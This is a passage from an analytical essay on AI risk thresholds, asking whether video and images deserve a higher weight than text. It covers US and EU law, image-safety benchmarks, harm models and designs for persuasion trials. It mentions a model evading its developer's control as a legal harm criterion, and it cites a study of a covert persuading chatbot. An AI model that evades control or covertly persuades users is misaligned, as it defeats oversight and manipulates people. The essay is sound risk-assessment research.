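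This bar is far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. But the law also limits *how* the harm must come about. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
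- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, took a similar approach but set a higher threshold for casualties. The harm had to include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and come about through a weapon or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

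Neither law's definition mentions modality, but their conditions exclude most visual harms. Sexual images of real people would not qualify, however many people they hurt, because neither law lists making them. A fake video of an explosion would not qualify if a person made and posted it, even if it caused a stampede that killed 60 people, because the model did not act on its own.

The fraud against Arup does not meet California's criteria because humans ran it and the loss, about US$25 million, was one fortieth of the $1 billion threshold. An AI agent that carried out such frauds by itself would meet the condition about theft, but it would also have to steal more than $1 billion in a single incident.

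Among visual outputs, these laws most clearly cover diagrams and videos that give expert-level help with a weapon. Such outputs would count because of the information in them, just as text would, so modality matters least here. The laws leave out intimate images and hoaxes, for which modality matters more.

The EU's AI Act has a much broader category, the "serious incident", which includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single sexual deepfake could meet that definition. But the category mainly triggers duties to report incidents after they happen, and does not set a capability limit for releasing a model.

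### How image benchmarks score risk

Researchers who test image generators also tend to start from content rules. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines 14 types of risky image based on the usage policies of seven companies and platforms. The types include explicit pornography, bloody scenes, drugs, theft, political figures, trademarked logos and copyrighted cartoon characters.

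The researchers began with 12,251 prompts, rewrote them for clarity and removed near-duplicates. They then ran the prompts through the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded any that failed to produce the intended risky image, which left 6,432.

Zhang and colleagues score a generator by having it make two images for each prompt. An AI model then checks each image against a description of the specific risky details to look for. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of the two images is risky, and the "risk ratio" is the share of prompts that succeed. The table shows three of the eight generators they tested.

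| Generator | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Average of all 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-alpha | 0.208 | 0.912 | 0.529 | 0.774 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.976 | 0.676 | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.923 |

Allowing two attempts makes generators look more alike than they are. If each image has a probability *p* of being risky, and the two images are independent, the risk ratio *r* is:

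*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

A ratio of 0.923 then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.72, and a ratio of 0.774 to about 0.52. Stable Diffusion 3's risk ratio is only 19% higher than PixArt-alpha's, but each of its images would be about 38% more likely to be risky. These figures are approximate because some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. The two-attempt score is still a reasonable measure of misuse, since someone who wants a forbidden image can try again.

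PixArt-alpha and Stable Diffusion 1.4 have almost the same average score, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit pornography for nearly five times as large a share of prompts. The average gives all 14 types equal weight, so a trademarked logo counts as much as explicit pornography. An evaluator worried about sexual images of real people would learn little from the average, and even the pornography score does not show whether a generator can reproduce a particular person's face.

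Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable generators tend to be riskier. Their prompt selection favours this conclusion, because they kept only prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, both fairly capable, and then tested those two generators along with six others. But the pattern also appears among the other six. The three least capable averaged between 0.774 and 0.820, and the three most capable between 0.881 and 0.903.

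The risk ratio measures how often a forbidden subject appears in an image, so a picture of a gun counts as risky even if it would not help anyone make or use one. FVH-Bench's scores for harmful usefulness come closer to measuring misuse. T2I-RiskyPrompt also has no text condition, so an evaluator can't tell from a risk ratio of 0.9 whether an image is more dangerous than a written description of the same scene.

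## How a modality weight would change a release threshold

A modality weight multiplies a risk score, so it has the same effect as lowering the release threshold for images and video. With a weight of 1.5, a threshold of 60 becomes 40 for visual outputs. The right weight varies with the audience and the kind of misuse. The weight also doesn't measure how much harm the model adds beyond what people could already do.

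### Harm as a product

An evaluator can write the expected yearly harm from a fabricated report as a product of six factors:

*H* = *A* × *U* × *R* × *B* × *E* × *S*

- *A* (attempts) is how many times a year people try to misuse the model in this way.
- *U* (usable output) is the chance that an attempt produces something good enough to use.
- *R* (reach) is how many people see each usable output.
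- *B* (belief) is the chance that someone who sees it believes it.
- *E* (effect) is the chance that a believer then does something harmful.
- *S* (severity) is the average harm from each such action.

Suppose people make 200 attempts a year to fake a written report of an explosion at a ministry, and half succeed. Each successful fake reaches 20,000 people, 10% believe it, 1% of the believers sell their shares in a panic, and each seller loses $500. The expected harm is 200 × 0.5 × 20,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × $500 = $1 million a year.

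Researchers who model other kinds of misuse use shorter versions. For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also multiplies attempts, success and damage. The longer version is useful here because modality can raise some factors and lower others.

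The calculation needs fewer factors for some harms. A forged payslip only has to fool one landlord, so *R* is 1. A sexual image of a real person does much of its harm whether or not anyone believes it, so that part of the calculation omits *B*.

### The weight and the threshold

The modality weight *M* is the harm from the visual version divided by the harm from the text version, for matched content:

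*M* = *H*(visual) ÷ *H*(text)

Any factor that is the same in the video and text versions cancels out. If a video of the explosion convinces 15% of its audience and the text convinces 10%, and nothing else differs, *M* is 1.5. If the model is also half as likely to produce a usable video as a usable text, *M* falls to 0.75.

Both figures can be right because they apply to different evaluations. An evaluator should use 1.5 to score a finished clip, since the failed attempts no longer matter once the clip exists, and 0.75 to score the whole model.

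Now suppose that a developer must add safeguards once a model's score *s* reaches a threshold *T*. With a weight, the condition *s* ≥ *T* becomes *M* × *s* ≥ *T*, and dividing both sides by *M* gives:

*s* ≥ *T* ÷ *M*

If *T* is 60, a weight of 1.5 lowers the threshold to 40, and a weight of 0.75 raises it to 80. A weight of 1.5 therefore changes the decision only for models that score at least 40 but below 60, which would pass without the weight but need safeguards with it.

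Multiplying a score by a modality weight works only if the score is proportional to harm, so that a score of 40 means twice as much harm as a score of 20. Many developers describe their thresholds in words or use levels such as "high" and "critical". To apply a weight of 1.5, they would first have to estimate how much harm each level represents.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar multiplier for how a developer releases a model. Their "exposure scalar" is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and sometimes higher for a model that anyone can download. Under their central assumptions, a model with advanced cyber abilities would stay below $1 billion of added harm a year only if the scalar fell to about 0.015. That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year with public access (1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67). They chose the inputs as illustrations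 and describe the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their model. For most kinds of misuse, a modality weight would currently rest on similar guesswork.

### Why the weight is not constant

Even if video had exactly the same psychological effect on everyone, *M* would vary with how many people believed the text. Take the 0.26 SD by which genuine political clips beat transcripts on believability in the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues. To turn this into a number of believers, assume that people's judgements follow a bell curve with the same spread in both formats, and that someone counts as a believer above a fixed point on the scale. If *p* is the share of readers who believe the text, the share of viewers who believe the video is:

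Φ(*z*(*p*) + 0.26)

Here Φ reverses *z*, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share.

| Readers who believe the text | Viewers who believe the video | Ratio (*M*) | Extra believers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 9 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 53 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 103 |
| 90% | 94% | 1.04 | 38 |

The effect is 0.26 SD in every row, but an implausible hoax gets a large weight and a plausible one gets almost none. The row with the largest ratio also has the fewest extra believers. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing added risk in absolute terms to avoid this problem, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

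Medical researchers make the same conversion when they estimate how many patients a drug will help. *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d* (Furukawa and Leucht, 2011) tested it on data from 4,278 patients in ten trials of schizophrenia drugs. A method that used the share of patients who improved on the comparison treatment gave estimates within the observed range in 35 of 36 cases. A method that ignored that share, and so gave one answer for each effect size, did so in only 20.

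In one of their comparisons, the drug olanzapine had an effect of 0.34 SD over a placebo. If "improvement" meant a 10% drop in symptoms, 42% of the placebo group improved, and the drug multiplied that share by about 1.4. If it meant a 70% drop, the placebo share was only 6% and the multiplier was about 1.7. The 1.7 is imprecise because so few patients improved that much, but the rise in the multiplier matches the table.

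### How a single weight fails

#### Factors that depend on one another

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the people who believe a fake are not the people who can act on it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes a fabricated image of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire after an Iranian attack. People in Dubai knew it was false, and people elsewhere who believed it could do nothing harmful in response.

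Imagine that 100,000 people see such an image and 10,000 of them live in the city. Only 2% of the residents believe it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 18.2% of viewers believe it and 10% live close enough to act. Multiplying these two rates gives 1,820 residents who might panic, but only 200 residents believe the image.

The remedy is to define each factor for the people left over from the previous step, so that *E* is the chance that a *believer* acts, not an average viewer. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of a cyberattack this way but neglect some other correlations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls for future models to include such dependencies explicitly. The difficulty also affects older risk models. US agencies have multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which buildings and networks to protect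 from terrorists, and Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that limitations in such methods can undermine those decisions.

Reach and belief can also be related. In the study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, one AI-generated video of a cruise ship dumping sewage at sea got more than 1.8 million views, but the responses were overwhelmingly sceptical. A weight that combined video's typical reach with its typical believability would badly overstate the harm from that clip.

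#### Counting realism twice

If an evaluator shows people a model-generated video of an explosion and 15% believe it, that 15% already includes any advantage video has over text. Multiplying it by a modality weight of 1.5, to get 22.5%, would count that advantage twice. The weight should apply only to a score that leaves modality out, such as an estimate based on the content of the claim. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using actual view counts for videos and then adding a weight because videos spread further.

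#### A text baseline near zero

Text does so little of the harm done by forged documents and intimate images that the ratio of visual harm to text harm becomes huge and unstable. If plain text is worthless to a forger, it scores 0, and an evaluator who multiplies that score by any weight still gets 0, so the most dangerous visual outputs could get the lowest scores.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a similar problem with attacks that nobody could previously carry out. The baseline for these attacks is zero, so researchers can't express the change as a multiple of it and have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts directly.

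#### Attackers who choose

An average weight doesn't account for attackers choosing whichever of text or video works better. For example, a fraudster can send a written invoice to one company and stage a video call for another.

| Target | Harm from text | Harm from video | Harm if the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that pays invoices without a call | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Company that insists on a video call | 2 | 12 | 12 |
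| Average | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The averages give a weight of 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.3, but a model that offers both modalities does more harm than the average for either one. Blocking video would reduce the harm from 11 to 6, because the fraudster would go back to writing to everyone.

#### Outputs that combine modalities

In the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a written message prepared the employee for the fake video call. Suppose the message alone would have fooled 5% of employees, an unexpected call alone 2%, and the two together 40%. Weighting the message and the call separately would not produce the 40% figure.

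Evaluators may not be able to tell which modality to weight. *AMMeBa* (2024), an analysis of 135,838 fact checks, found that the images involved very often contain text, and that this text often states the false claim itself. An evaluator would do better to score the picture, the text in it and its caption together.

### What the model adds

A modality weight compares a video with a text, but release decisions also depend on the model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They were writing about models that anyone can download, but the steps also work for other releases:

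1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Examine the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For fake news footage, the second step has to include old footage with a false caption. *AMMeBa* found that the most common way to mislead with an image was to attach a false claim to it, frequently without altering the image. A hoaxer who wants to show an explosion can often use real footage of one from another country.

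If a written report in the ministry example does 10 units of harm and a convincing AI-made video does 15, *M* is 1.5. Without the model, the hoaxer could still write the report, and might also find old footage that would do 13 units. In that case, the model adds only 2 units. If no suitable footage exists and a crude edit would do only 6 units, the hoaxer's best alternative is the written report, and the model adds 5. The weight is 1.5 in both cases, but the marginal risk is more than twice as high in the second.

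The hoaxer can already write the report, so a text-only model would add nothing here except making hoaxes easier to produce. Multiplying its marginal risk of 0 by 1.5 would still give 0, so an evaluator can't calculate the marginal risk of video by multiplying the marginal risk of text by *M*.

Most false content that fact-checkers examine still doesn't involve AI. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of the checks published by the British charity Full Fact from January 2025 to March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Across Europe, the European Digital Media Observatory (2026) put the share at 15% in mid-2026, or 210 of 1,361 articles. These figures depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine, and they count items rather than harm. Still, they show that an evaluator can't attribute all the harm from visual misinformation to a new generator.

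Ideally, an evaluator would see what happens when a generator is shut down. The European Digital Media Observatory recorded a fall in AI-made content in April 2026 and suggested that the closure of OpenAI's Sora app and a lack of major crises might have contributed. But Sora closed on 26 April, so its closure can explain little of that month's fall unless people had already stopped using it.

#### Where generators add most

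Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent, but reached a very different conclusion about disinformation. People have long used Photoshop to make such sexual images, but image models that users can adapt to a particular person made this much easier for non-experts. For disinformation, they noted that distributing the content, for example by running accounts that escape moderation, probably costs more than making it. A generator that halves the cost of making a fake may therefore reduce the total cost of a campaign only slightly.

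They also found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had not completed all the steps. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

#### Which baseline?

Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the baseline includes AI systems already on the market. If every developer compares its generator with the best existing one, each release may add only 2 units of harm and pass, but ten such releases add 20. Comparing each generator with the tools of a fixed year would capture that total, but it might require a developer to restrict a model whose abilities people can already get elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting the systems that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then use the others' recklessness to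 justify its own.

### Four answers for two models

Two hypothetical models illustrate how the four possible answers differ in practice. Quill produces only text, and Reel produces video with sound. An evaluator scores each model on three kinds of misuse, based on what its content could cause, regardless of modality. A developer must add safeguards to a model if any of its scores reaches 60.

Reel's scores appear unweighted, with a single weight of 1.5, and with a separate weight for each kind of misuse. The impersonation weight of 3.5 comes from the earlier example of 100 firms that check payment requests in different ways.

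| Misuse | Quill | Reel, no weight | Reel, single weight | Reel, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 45 | 45 | 67.5 | 54 (× 1.2) |
| Impersonation for fraud | 30 | 30 | 45 | 105 (× 3.5) |
| Weapon instructions | 55 | 42 | 63 | 42 (× 1) |

With no weight, both models pass, and the evaluator overlooks the fact that Reel can imitate an executive on a video call.

A single weight puts Reel over the threshold for false news and weapons, but still misses impersonation. The weapons result is backwards, because Quill gives better instructions but only Reel needs safeguards. Reel crosses the threshold because it presents its instructions as a film.

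Separate weights for each harm flag Reel only for impersonation. This better matches how the harms arise, but it assumes that Reel's fakes are as convincing as those used to set the weight of 3.5.

Separate visual tests would check that assumption. Before testing Reel, the developer might set limits of 20 in 100 finance employees paying after a fake call and 30% of viewers believing a fabricated news clip. Suppose only 12 employees pay, because Reel's lip movements lag behind the voice, but 38% of viewers believe its crowd scenes. Reel would then need safeguards against false news but not against impersonation, the reverse of what the separate weights suggested. Quill would need no visual test unless it could write code that displays a forged document.

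The direct tests give the most information about Reel, but they cost more and leave the developer with limits in different units. Koessler and colleagues note that a common unit of risk helps companies divide their safety effort consistently. A developer can't tell from "12 employees" and "38% of viewers" which problem deserves more effort.

Extra thresholds can also loosen the overall limit by accident. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. A developer who allowed up to 60 units of harm from text and then allowed another 60 from video would double the total harm allowed.

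### The case for a simple weight

The most obvious reason to use a simple weight is caution. Nobody knows the right value for a new generator, and underestimating its danger could be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. For large accidents, some regulators lower the acceptable probability more than proportionally as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

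But the Dutch rule depends on the size of the accident, not its form. An evaluator could copy it by lowering the threshold for any output that might cause many deaths, whether text or video. A weight on all visual outputs would apply the same margin to a fake celebrity interview and a fake missile warning, and none to a written plan for an attack.

A single number is also easy to use. Auditors can check it, and a company can't lower its score by arguing about which of 12 weights applies. It also covers misuses that nobody has thought of. This is an advantage because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The number could still be manipulated, because someone has to choose it and companies have an incentive to keep risk estimates low.

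The argument from rare events is harder to dismiss. A mob attack or a bank run may begin with a few people who are completely convinced, and a small average shift can greatly increase their number. If 1 reader in 1,000 is convinced enough to act, video's modest average effect of 0.26 SD raises the figure to about 2.3 viewers in 1,000.

This calculation assumes the bell curve holds at its far edge, where experiments with a few hundred people per group have almost no data. It also applies to anything that shifts opinion. A chatbot that moved people by 0.5 SD would raise the same figure from 1 to about 5 in 1,000, so an evaluator who accepts the argument for video must also worry about persuasive text.

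### The case for no weight

Those who would leave modality out can point to evidence that most fakes have little effect. In the largest comparison with text, video changed attitudes by only about 0.1 standard deviations more. Of the 112 pieces of mostly AI-made content that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. In 24 of those cases, too few people believed the claim, and in 19, acting on it would have had no serious consequences, as with a picture of a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires.

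The other 46 pieces did have such potential, however, in areas from fraud to social unrest. The sample also can't settle the question of modality, because it was not designed to compare formats. An evaluator who uses no weight is in effect using a weight of 1, which is also an estimate and is plainly too low for forged documents.

A weight would also restrict people who use video for good reasons, such as a director who needs a burning ministry for a film or a charity that needs an animated guide for people who can't read well. With a weight of 1.5, a developer would have to restrict generators that score from 40 to 60, even where their content is no more harmful than text the developer would release freely. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that measuring marginal risk doesn't settle such cases, because their framework has no way to compare the benefits of a release with its risks.

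How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If crossing it means withholding the model, too high a weight could deprive the director and the charity of a useful tool. If crossing it means blocking realistic pictures of identifiable people, or requiring extra checks before a user can make simulated news footage, most of their work could go ahead.

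## How the difference between modalities could be measured

A randomised trial could estimate a modality weight for false news by showing people the same claims as text, as images with text and as video, all made by the model under test. About 230 people per format would be enough to detect genuine video's advantage over a transcript in believability. Detecting its smaller advantage in changing attitudes would take about 2,450 per format, and estimating a weight precisely enough to be useful can take that many even for belief. Evaluators can't stage a bank run or a riot, so they would still depend on expert judgement to link belief to serious harm.

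### The groups to compare

Before a developer releases a model that makes text, images and video, evaluators could give it a list of false claims, such as an explosion at a ministry, and have it present each claim in several formats. Skilled people would make their own versions with existing tools. Each study participant would then see one randomly chosen version of a claim, or nothing about it.

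| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A description of everything in the AI-made video | Isolates the effect of format |
| Natural text | The most convincing post the model can write | Shows what a hoaxer could do with text |
| Image with text | An AI-made image and a short caption | Tests still images |
| Video | An AI-made video with sound | Tests video |
| Human-made text, image and video (three groups) | Versions made without the model | Shows what the model adds |
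| No message | Something unrelated | Shows what people think anyway |

The no-message group is necessary because the weight compares how much each message changes what people believe, and some people would believe the claim without seeing either message. Suppose 5% of people who have seen nothing say that the ministry probably exploded, compared with 25% of those who read the text and 35% of those who watch the video. The text adds 20 percentage points and the video adds 30, so the weight is 1.5. Ignoring the 5% and dividing 35 by 25 would understate the weight as 1.4.

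The human-made versions have to be good, or the trial will exaggerate what the model adds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over random members of the public was twice its lead over coached debaters. To find strong opponents for the AI, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 people and recruited 87 of the best. They also paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. A video trial would need similarly motivated editors and writers, free to use any existing tool or to put a false caption on old footage.

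Evaluators also have to choose the AI-made versions fairly. Xue and colleagues tested 58 candidate videos on 100 people and kept 42 for their study of sharing. A pilot like this removes bad clips, but comparing the best of 20 videos with the first text the model wrote would inflate video's advantage. Every format should get the same number of attempts and the same pilot. Evaluators could also use the share of attempts that were usable as the chance of usable output in the risk estimate.

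### Why the text needs two versions

Comparing a video with its transcript isolates the effect of format. Wittenberg and colleagues used this comparison and concluded that as much as half of video's effect on attitudes came from something other than the information in it.

A transcript of a fake video matches the video's content, but a hoaxer wouldn't post one. "The camera shakes, smoke rises from the left wing and a woman screams" is an odd way to report an explosion. A hoaxer would write an urgent alert in the style of a news agency, leave out the shaking camera and perhaps add a casualty count. Comparing that alert with the video is more realistic, but it can't isolate the effect of format because the content differs too.

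Testing both versions gives evaluators two weights. If the video convinces an extra 30% of people, the transcript 20% and the alert 25%, the video's weight is 1.5 relative to the transcript and 1.2 relative to the alert. A release decision should use 1.2, because the hoaxer would otherwise post the alert. The 1.5 is more useful to researchers who want to know why video convinces people.

### Forced exposure and free choice

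In most of the experiments on belief, participants had to watch or read what they received. This measures only the effect of modality on someone who is already paying attention. On a real feed, people first decide whether to stop. To include that decision, evaluators could place the test post among 40 others in a mock feed, let participants scroll as they like, and then question everyone, including those who scrolled past it.

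The two designs can give very different weights. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment with political advertisements, video moved attitudes by 0.15 SD and text by 0.07 SD, a ratio of about 2.1. Suppose that in a feed, 60% of people stop for the video and 30% for the text. Averaged over everyone, the effects become 0.09 and 0.021 SD, and the ratio rises to 4.3. The ratio could also fall, because people can take in a short text such as "Explosion at the ministry" without stopping, whereas they may need to watch a video for several seconds to get its point.

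In the free-choice design, evaluators must compare everyone offered the video with everyone offered the text. Comparing only those who stopped to watch or read would undo the randomisation, because the video may attract people with little interest in news who would have ignored the text.

A field experiment with chatbots shows how large the gap between forced and natural exposure can be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot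 openly tried to persuade them. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely the covert chatbot had a chance to persuade. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert persuasion affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057 SD, still only a sixth of 0.36. The covert chatbot raised the subject in passing, so its users also got a weaker message.

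A modality trial can avoid this ambiguity by randomly assigning participants to forced or free exposure and using the same posts for both. The chatbot experiment did not compare formats, so it can't show whether video would lose as much of its effect outside the laboratory.

### What to measure and when

Five outcomes would cover most of the path from a fake to its effects:

- Belief: how sure participants are that the ministry exploded and, as a separate question, whether they think the report or footage is genuine.
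- Attitude: for example, how strongly they support retaliation against whoever the post blames.
- Costly behaviour: what they do when a mistake costs them money.
- Sharing: whether they press a share button in the mock feed, as well as whether they say they would.
- Source memory: whether they later remember who posted the claim and any reason to doubt it.

The two belief questions have to be separate because people can doubt a deepfake and still absorb its claim, as Weikmann and colleagues found.

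Averages can also hide different kinds of change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares a model's influence with that of static flip cards. It distinguishes people who switch sides on a 0–100 scale from people who become more certain of their existing view, and it measures behaviour separately from both. A video that only strengthens existing views could still help start a riot, but it would win few new votes in a referendum.

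To measure costly behaviour, researchers could ask participants to bet part of a £1 bonus on whether the explosion happened. Someone who claims to believe the video but won't risk 20p on it is unlikely to sell shares because of it.

A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether video's weight relative to text changes with time. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. If video kept 60% of its effect and text only 40%, a weight of 1.2 would grow to 1.8. Wittenberg and colleagues took no later measurements, so they could not tell whether video's advantage lasts.

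### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, *d*, measured in SD units. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, which means that 5% of trials would show a significant difference by chance if none existed. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

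*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter 0.5% significance level when researchers claim a new effect. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required sample size by about 70%.

| Effect to detect | Earlier result of this size | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 SD | Video against transcript, belief | 230 | 390 |
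| 0.11 SD | Image with text against text, belief | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 0.08 SD | Video against transcript, attitudes | 2,450 | 4,160 |

The 0.11 SD comes from the Israeli experiment on climate misinformation, which had only about a 16% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

These numbers may be too optimistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study, the effect is typically less than half its original size. Detecting an effect of 0.13 SD instead of 0.26 would take about 930 people per group. Effects are also smaller when people can choose whether to look. If only 30% stop to look, and the others are unaffected, an attitude difference of 0.08 SD shrinks to 0.024 SD, which would take about 27,000 people per group to detect.

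Detecting a difference is also easier than setting a weight. The next table gives the 95% range for the weight, assuming that nobody would believe the claim without seeing one of the versions.

| Readers and viewers who believe | Weight | Range with 230 per group | Range with 2,450 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 1.2 | 1.02 to 1.42 | 1.14 to 1.26 |
| 10% and 15% | 1.5 | 0.91 to 2.46 | 1.29 to 1.75 |

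With 230 people per group, an evaluator studying an implausible hoax could not tell whether video deserved a weight of 0.9 or 2.4.

Showing each person several claims reduces the number of participants needed. Wittenberg and colleagues obtained 16,735 observations from 4,266 people this way in their first experiment. Eight groups of 2,450 judgements would require 19,600 in total, which about 4,900 people could provide by judging four claims each.

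### Why the trial needs many claims

A trial that used only one video of a fabricated explosion would measure the effect of that particular video, which might have unusually realistic smoke or an unusually dull transcript. Groh and colleagues suggest that small sets of examples may explain why earlier studies of modality reached different results. The study of WhatsApp rumours in India used three stories, and the study about flight MH370 and Ukraine used two.

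A multilevel model allows for this by estimating the average effect of video and its variation between claims and people at the same time. In a simple version, person *i*'s answer about claim *j* is:

*y* = *a* + *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ + (*b* + *b*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ) × *V* + *e*

*V* is 1 for video and 0 for text, so *b* is video's average advantage. The terms *b*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ show how much this person and this claim shift that advantage from the average. The terms *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ account for some people being more trusting and some claims more plausible, and *e* is everything else.

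Suppose video's advantage varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.15. With three claims, the average advantage would have a margin of error of at least ±0.17 SD (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ √3), even if a million people took part. With 48 claims, that minimum falls to ±0.04 SD. Detecting an average advantage of 0.08 SD would take at least 28 claims, however many people took part. With 72 claims, it would take about 4,000 people per group, compared with 2,450 if the advantage were the same for every claim.

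The variation was small for the genuine clips Wittenberg and colleagues used. It could be larger for fabricated ones, because a generator may make convincing crowds but unconvincing fires. Evaluators should therefore take the claims from a broad list of likely hoaxes, drawn up before anyone knows which ones the model can depict well.

This kind of trial gives a weight only for false news. To study payment fraud, evaluators would need finance employees and fake requests. To study forged documents, they would need people who check documents for a living.

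### What a trial cannot reach

Researchers can test whether people will bet 50p on an explosion, but it would be unethical to run an experiment to see how many would join a mob. People convinced enough to act are also hard to study because they are so rare. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 readers and 2.3 in 1,000 viewers, as in the earlier calculation for extreme believers. A group of 2,450 readers would then include two or three of them, and a group of 2,450 viewers would include five or six. Reliably detecting the difference would take about 15,000 people per group.

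Spread is also hard to test, because posting a hoax about an explosion on a real platform would deceive people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can observe hoaxes that others have posted, as Drolsbach and Pröllochs did on X, but those videos and texts make different claims. Researchers could keep the claims constant by recruiting a closed network of volunteers in which each person sees what earlier ones chose to share, but this would leave out recommendation algorithms and accounts with a million followers.

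The follow-up creates its own ethical problem. Researchers who deceive participants normally debrief them, or explain the deception, at the end of the session. If they debrief people on the first day, they can't measure what a deceived person believes three weeks later, but waiting would leave some people believing for three weeks that a ministry exploded.

As a compromise, researchers could use claims that do little damage if believed, such as a fire at an empty warehouse in a distant country, and send the explanation on a fixed date to every participant, including those who have dropped out. However, people may examine a report of a trivial fire less carefully than one of an attack, so the measured weight might not apply to more serious claims. Researchers should also check that the debriefing worked, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that warnings only partly undo a deepfake's influence.

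### Expert raters and the Full Fact study

Experts can judge how likely a fake is to cause harms that can't be staged in a trial. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a 2026 study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, used this approach to rate 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the study.

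The ratings follow a model that Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, bases on 250 earlier false or misleading claims. It asks three questions in turn:

1. If people believed the claim, would they have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the capacity and motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeatedly?

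The number of believers needed to cause harm depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, but only one was needed to attack the restaurant, whereas a damaging boycott needs thousands. The model also allows for harm without belief, as when a false post distresses someone who has been through a trauma.

Of the 112 items, 94 created a substantively false understanding, and 46 (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause specific harms or had already contributed to them. The harms ranged from vigilante violence to financial loss.

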